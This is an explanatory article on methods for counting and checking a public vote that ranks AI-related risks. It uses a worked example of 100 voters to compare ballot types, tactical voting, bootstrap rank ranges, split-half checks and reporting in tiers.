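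When each person ticks two risks, job loss gets no ticks, because it is the third choice of 45 people and the fourth choice of 35. Loss of control comes third, with ticks from 20 committed supporters. If each person ticked three risks, job loss would get at least 45 ticks and biased decisions at least 35, while loss of control would stay at 20 and finish last.

Job loss is ahead of loss of control in the pairwise vote but behind it in the quadratic vote. Eighty people care more about job loss, so it wins the pairwise vote 80 to 20. But 45 of them prefer it by only one unit and the other 35 by two, for a total of 115 units. The remaining 20 prefer loss of control by eight units each, for a total of 160. The quadratic ballot records how strongly each person prefers one risk to the other, so loss of control leads by 45 votes.

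Fraud loses the budget vote because its measure costs 70, which leaves room for only one other. The group of 45 can get a sum of 12 from the three measures that won, but only 11 from fraud and job loss. The group of 35 prefers disinformation, job loss and biased decisions, with a sum of 14, to any set that includes fraud. Only the group of 20 does best by picking fraud, along with loss of control. If the fraud measure cost 40, all 100 people would pick it.

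Rey and Maly point out that knapsack ballots give very little information when every measure costs the whole budget, because each voter can then pick only a favourite. In that case fraud would win with 45 votes, against 35 for disinformation and 20 for loss of control.

In a real vote, organisers would see only the ballots, not the numbers behind them. Rey and Maly warn against treating ballots as people's private preferences, since people may vote tactically or not know exactly what they want.

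### What tactical voting would change

Suppose the organisers promise to act on the top three risks in the quadratic vote. The group of 45 would slightly prefer job loss to loss of control in third place. Each member has spent 9 credits on three votes for loss of control and 16 on four votes for job loss. If each member moves the 9 credits to job loss, the total of 25 there is enough for five votes. Job loss rises from 305 to 350, and loss of control falls from 350 to 215.

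Each person gives up three votes on one risk to gain one on the other, which moves the gap between the two by four. Twelve of the 45 would be enough to reverse the order.

If all 45 did it, the group of 20 couldn't restore the original order. Its members already cast nine votes each for loss of control, and putting all their credits there would give them only one more vote each. Loss of control would then have 235 votes and job loss 330.

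### Which decision each result suits

An approval vote suits screening, which means deciding which risks stay on the list. In the example, all five stay. In *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, Lackner and Maly (2020) explain that approval ballots are common for shortlisting because ranking a long list is impractical. They recommend letting the votes determine how many items stay, so that items with equal scores are kept or dropped together.

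Organisers still have to choose where to cut. Lackner and Maly give an example with ten voters and eight candidates, whose scores are 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0. Several reasonable rules produce shortlists of different lengths:

| Rule | Candidates kept |
|---|---|
| Keep only those with the top score | 2 |
| Keep the fewest candidates that together hold more than half of all ticks | 3 |
| Keep those with more than 50% approval | 5 |
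| Stop when a candidate's score exceeds the next two combined | 7 |

An organiser who picks the rule after seeing the scores can choose which candidates advance, so the rule needs to be public before the vote. A rule that fixes the number of places can still leave a tie for the last one. In the first stage of *HybridQuestion* (2026), a project to identify important research questions, 30 human voters and 70 AI agents used unlimited approval to cut 100 candidates to 30. If two candidates had tied for thirtieth place, the organisers would have needed another way to choose between them.

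If an agenda should reflect what most people would put first and has only two places, the choose-two ballot is enough. Fraud and disinformation take both places, as they do under pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison is more useful for filling a third place, because it separates job loss from biased decisions, while the choose-two ballot leaves both at zero. It puts job loss third, and a majority ranks job loss above loss of control.

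The quadratic ballot suits an organiser who wants a small group with strong feelings to have a chance against a larger group that cares less. Here it puts loss of control third, but it doesn't guarantee such a group a place. If the group backing loss of control had 14 members instead of 20, that risk would have 296 votes, behind job loss with 299.

A guarantee has to come from the aggregation rule. Lackner and Skowron (2017), in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, show this with 100 voters and five candidates, three of whom can win. Sixty-six voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Three aims lead to three sets of winners:

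| Aim | Possible winners |
|---|---|
| Choose the candidates with the most support | a, b, c |
| Represent groups in proportion to their size | a, b, d |
| Give as many voters as possible at least one winner | a, d, e |

The first aim suits a laboratory that wants its three most widely supported priorities. A public body that has promised to represent different communities would probably choose the second. The third can give a place to a single voter, which is hard to justify when each place requires a year of staff time.

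*An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar the winning sets are when different rules are applied to the same simulated elections. Organisers can make the same comparison with real ballots. In the invented example, the top three under the pairwise and quadratic counts have two risks in common, so the choice between these counts affects only the third place.

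The knapsack result is the most useful for spending decisions, provided the costs are realistic. The three funded measures have a combined intensity of 1,145, while the best affordable set that includes fraud has 920. Reporting this result as "the public cares least about fraud" would be misleading.

### Resampling the ballots

So far the 100 people have been the whole public. If they were a random sample from a larger public, another sample would contain slightly different numbers from each group, and some ranks might change.

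Organisers can use a resampling method called the bootstrap to estimate how much each risk's rank might vary between samples of voters. They draw 100 ballots at random from the 100 they have, putting each one back before the next draw, so some ballots appear several times and others not at all. They count the new set, record each risk's rank, and repeat the process thousands of times. Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of a risk's ranks leaves an approximate 95% range.

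Fraud comes first, disinformation second and biased decisions last in more than 99% of resamples of the quadratic ballots. Job loss overtakes loss of control in about 11%, so both range from third to fourth. With the same mix of opinions, the gap between those two would reach the usual 5% significance level with about 275 voters, but an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 560.

Resampling has to keep each person's answers together. In a pairwise vote, that means drawing people instead of single comparisons, because someone who picks job loss once is likely to pick it again.

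A range of ranks can be lopsided, so giving a rank as "plus or minus" some number can mislead. Wright, Klein and Wieczorek resampled US Census Bureau estimates of commuting times in *An Overview of Some Concepts for Potential Use in Ranking Populations*. Nebraska had the third-shortest average commute, at 18.06 minutes, and its 90% range was third to sixth. The states in fourth to sixth place were within about 20 seconds of it, while the top two were more than a minute faster.

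### When near-ties mislead the resampling

Simple resampling is least reliable when items are nearly tied, which is when organisers of a risk vote most need it. Hall and Miller proved in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* (2009) that it can give the wrong distribution of ranks for near-ties, however large the sample. Resampling treats the gap in the data as the true gap, even if the true gap is zero. If the public cares equally about two risks, about one survey in five will still show one of them ahead in at least 90% of its resamples. Hall and Miller show that drawing smaller resamples can help, though organisers then have to choose a suitable size.

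A safer method compares items in pairs. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) develops it for polls in which each person names one option. For each pair, the analyst looks only at people who named one of the two and checks whether coin tosses could easily have produced the split. The more pairs the analyst tests, the stronger the evidence must be to count one item as clearly ahead of another. An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number clearly behind it.

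If each of the 100 people named only their greatest concern, the ranges would be:

| Risk | People naming it | 95% range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 45 | 1–2 |
| Disinformation | 35 | 1–3 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 2–3 |
| Job loss | 0 | 4–5 |
| Biased decisions | 0 | 4–5 |

Eighty people named fraud or disinformation. In 80 coin tosses, a given side would come up at least 45 times about 16% of the time, so the method doesn't settle which of the two ranks higher. Disinformation led loss of control 35 to 20, and a given side would come up at least 35 times in 55 tosses only about 3% of the time. That would look convincing if it were the only comparison, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard for testing several pairs.

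The more cautious method sometimes produces narrower ranges. When Bazylik and colleagues applied it to Australian survey data from Greater Melbourne, it placed the Greens exactly fourth, while resampling methods gave a range of third to seventh.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a package for the statistical software R that calculates these ranges, so organisers don't need to program them themselves. The package also calculates more general ranges for scores and averages, and can list every item that might belong in the top few. For two places and the first choices above, the list would contain fraud, disinformation and loss of control, so an organiser would know that the vote hadn't settled which two risks to choose.

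For pairwise votes, *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a method that simulates new answers from a fitted model and turns the results into ranges of ranks. The method also protects participants' privacy, which could help organisers who promised confidentiality.

### Comparing two halves

Another check is to split the participants at random into two halves and see whether their rankings agree. The halves can agree by chance in a single split, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad used 100 random splits in their test of best–worst scaling.

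A ranking based on half the data is less reliable than one based on all of it. If the average correlation between halves is r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full ranking as 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.6 between halves gives an estimated reliability of 0.75.

A survey can rank its questions reliably by one measure and unreliably by another. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers split survey respondents in half 1,000 times and compared the halves' rankings. The correlation was 0.98 when they ranked questions by average answer, but only 0.35 when they ranked them by differences related to ideology, or about 0.52 after correcting for the halved sample. An organiser who publishes separate priorities for political groups therefore needs to test those rankings too, even if the overall ranking is very stable.

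Two halves can also correlate highly and still disagree in a way that matters. If they differ only in the order of job loss and loss of control, their rank correlation across the five risks is still 0.9. On a list of 24 risks, one swap between neighbours leaves it above 0.999. Organisers with three places to fill should therefore also count how often the two halves choose the same three. With the 100 quadratic ballots, the halves disagree about the order of job loss and loss of control in roughly one split in five.

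### How few ballots could change the result

A stricter test is how few ballots someone would have to remove to change the order. In the quadratic vote, removing six members of the group of 20 would put job loss ahead of loss of control. Putting disinformation ahead of fraud would take 31 removals, so fraud's lead is much safer.

Even very large votes can fail this test. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from AI models. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. Their method looks for the most influential votes, removes them and recalculates the ranking, which took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 comparisons. It can miss some fragile results, so passing the test doesn't prove that a ranking is secure.

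This is a worst case, because chance would rarely remove exactly the votes that matter most. But organisers can use it to identify which ballots to inspect for fake accounts or mistakes.

### Reporting tiers

When the ranges of two risks overlap, organisers can put them in the same tier instead of publishing an order the data don't support. Resampling the quadratic ballots gives four tiers: fraud, then disinformation, then loss of control and job loss together, then biased decisions.

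Tiers don't always divide neatly. In the first-choice table, the range for disinformation overlaps with the ranges for fraud and loss of control, yet fraud is clearly ahead of loss of control. Putting all three in one tier would hide that difference, so organisers should publish the ranges with the tiers.

They should also base tiers on ranges of ranks or on tests of the differences, not on whether the margins of error around the scores overlap. In the expert study by Saeri and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%), but the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant. Wright and colleagues describe a correction that uses narrower intervals. For their commuting data, confidence intervals of about 77% were right for comparing states at an average significance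 level of 10%.

A fixed cut-off is a simpler way to form a tier, but it can be arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. They caution that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. A top tier of 18 would also exclude only six risks.

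### A second ballot for some of the participants

The checks so far all reuse the same answers, so they can't show whether a different ballot would have changed the order. Organisers can test this by giving a second ballot to a random subsample. If the hundred people had cast quadratic votes, a large enough subsample making pairwise comparisons would probably again rank fraud and disinformation in the first two places, but job loss third. The organisers would then know that third place depends on how much weight they give to strong feelings.

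The second ballot needs the same question and the same list. *Shortlisting* (2026) describes a process with a different purpose, in which one vote picks a shortlist and another makes the decision. Shortening the list needn't change which of the remaining risks people tick on an approval ballot, but on a quadratic ballot it frees the credits they had spent on the removed risks.

Suppose the organisers hold a second quadratic vote on only the two risks in the third tier, again with 100 credits each:

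| | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from the 45 | 360 | 270 |
| Votes from the 35 | 332 | 111 |
| Votes from the 20 | 22 | 199 |
| Total | 714 | 580 |

Job loss wins the run-off, although it was 45 votes behind on the full ballot and nobody has changed their mind. Most people had spent the bulk of their credits on fraud and disinformation and can now use them on these two risks. The group of 20 was already close to the maximum of ten votes each for loss of control, so it could add few. If the organisers plan to settle a near-tie with a run-off, they should announce it before the first vote, because the choice between a run-off and the original totals decides which risk wins.
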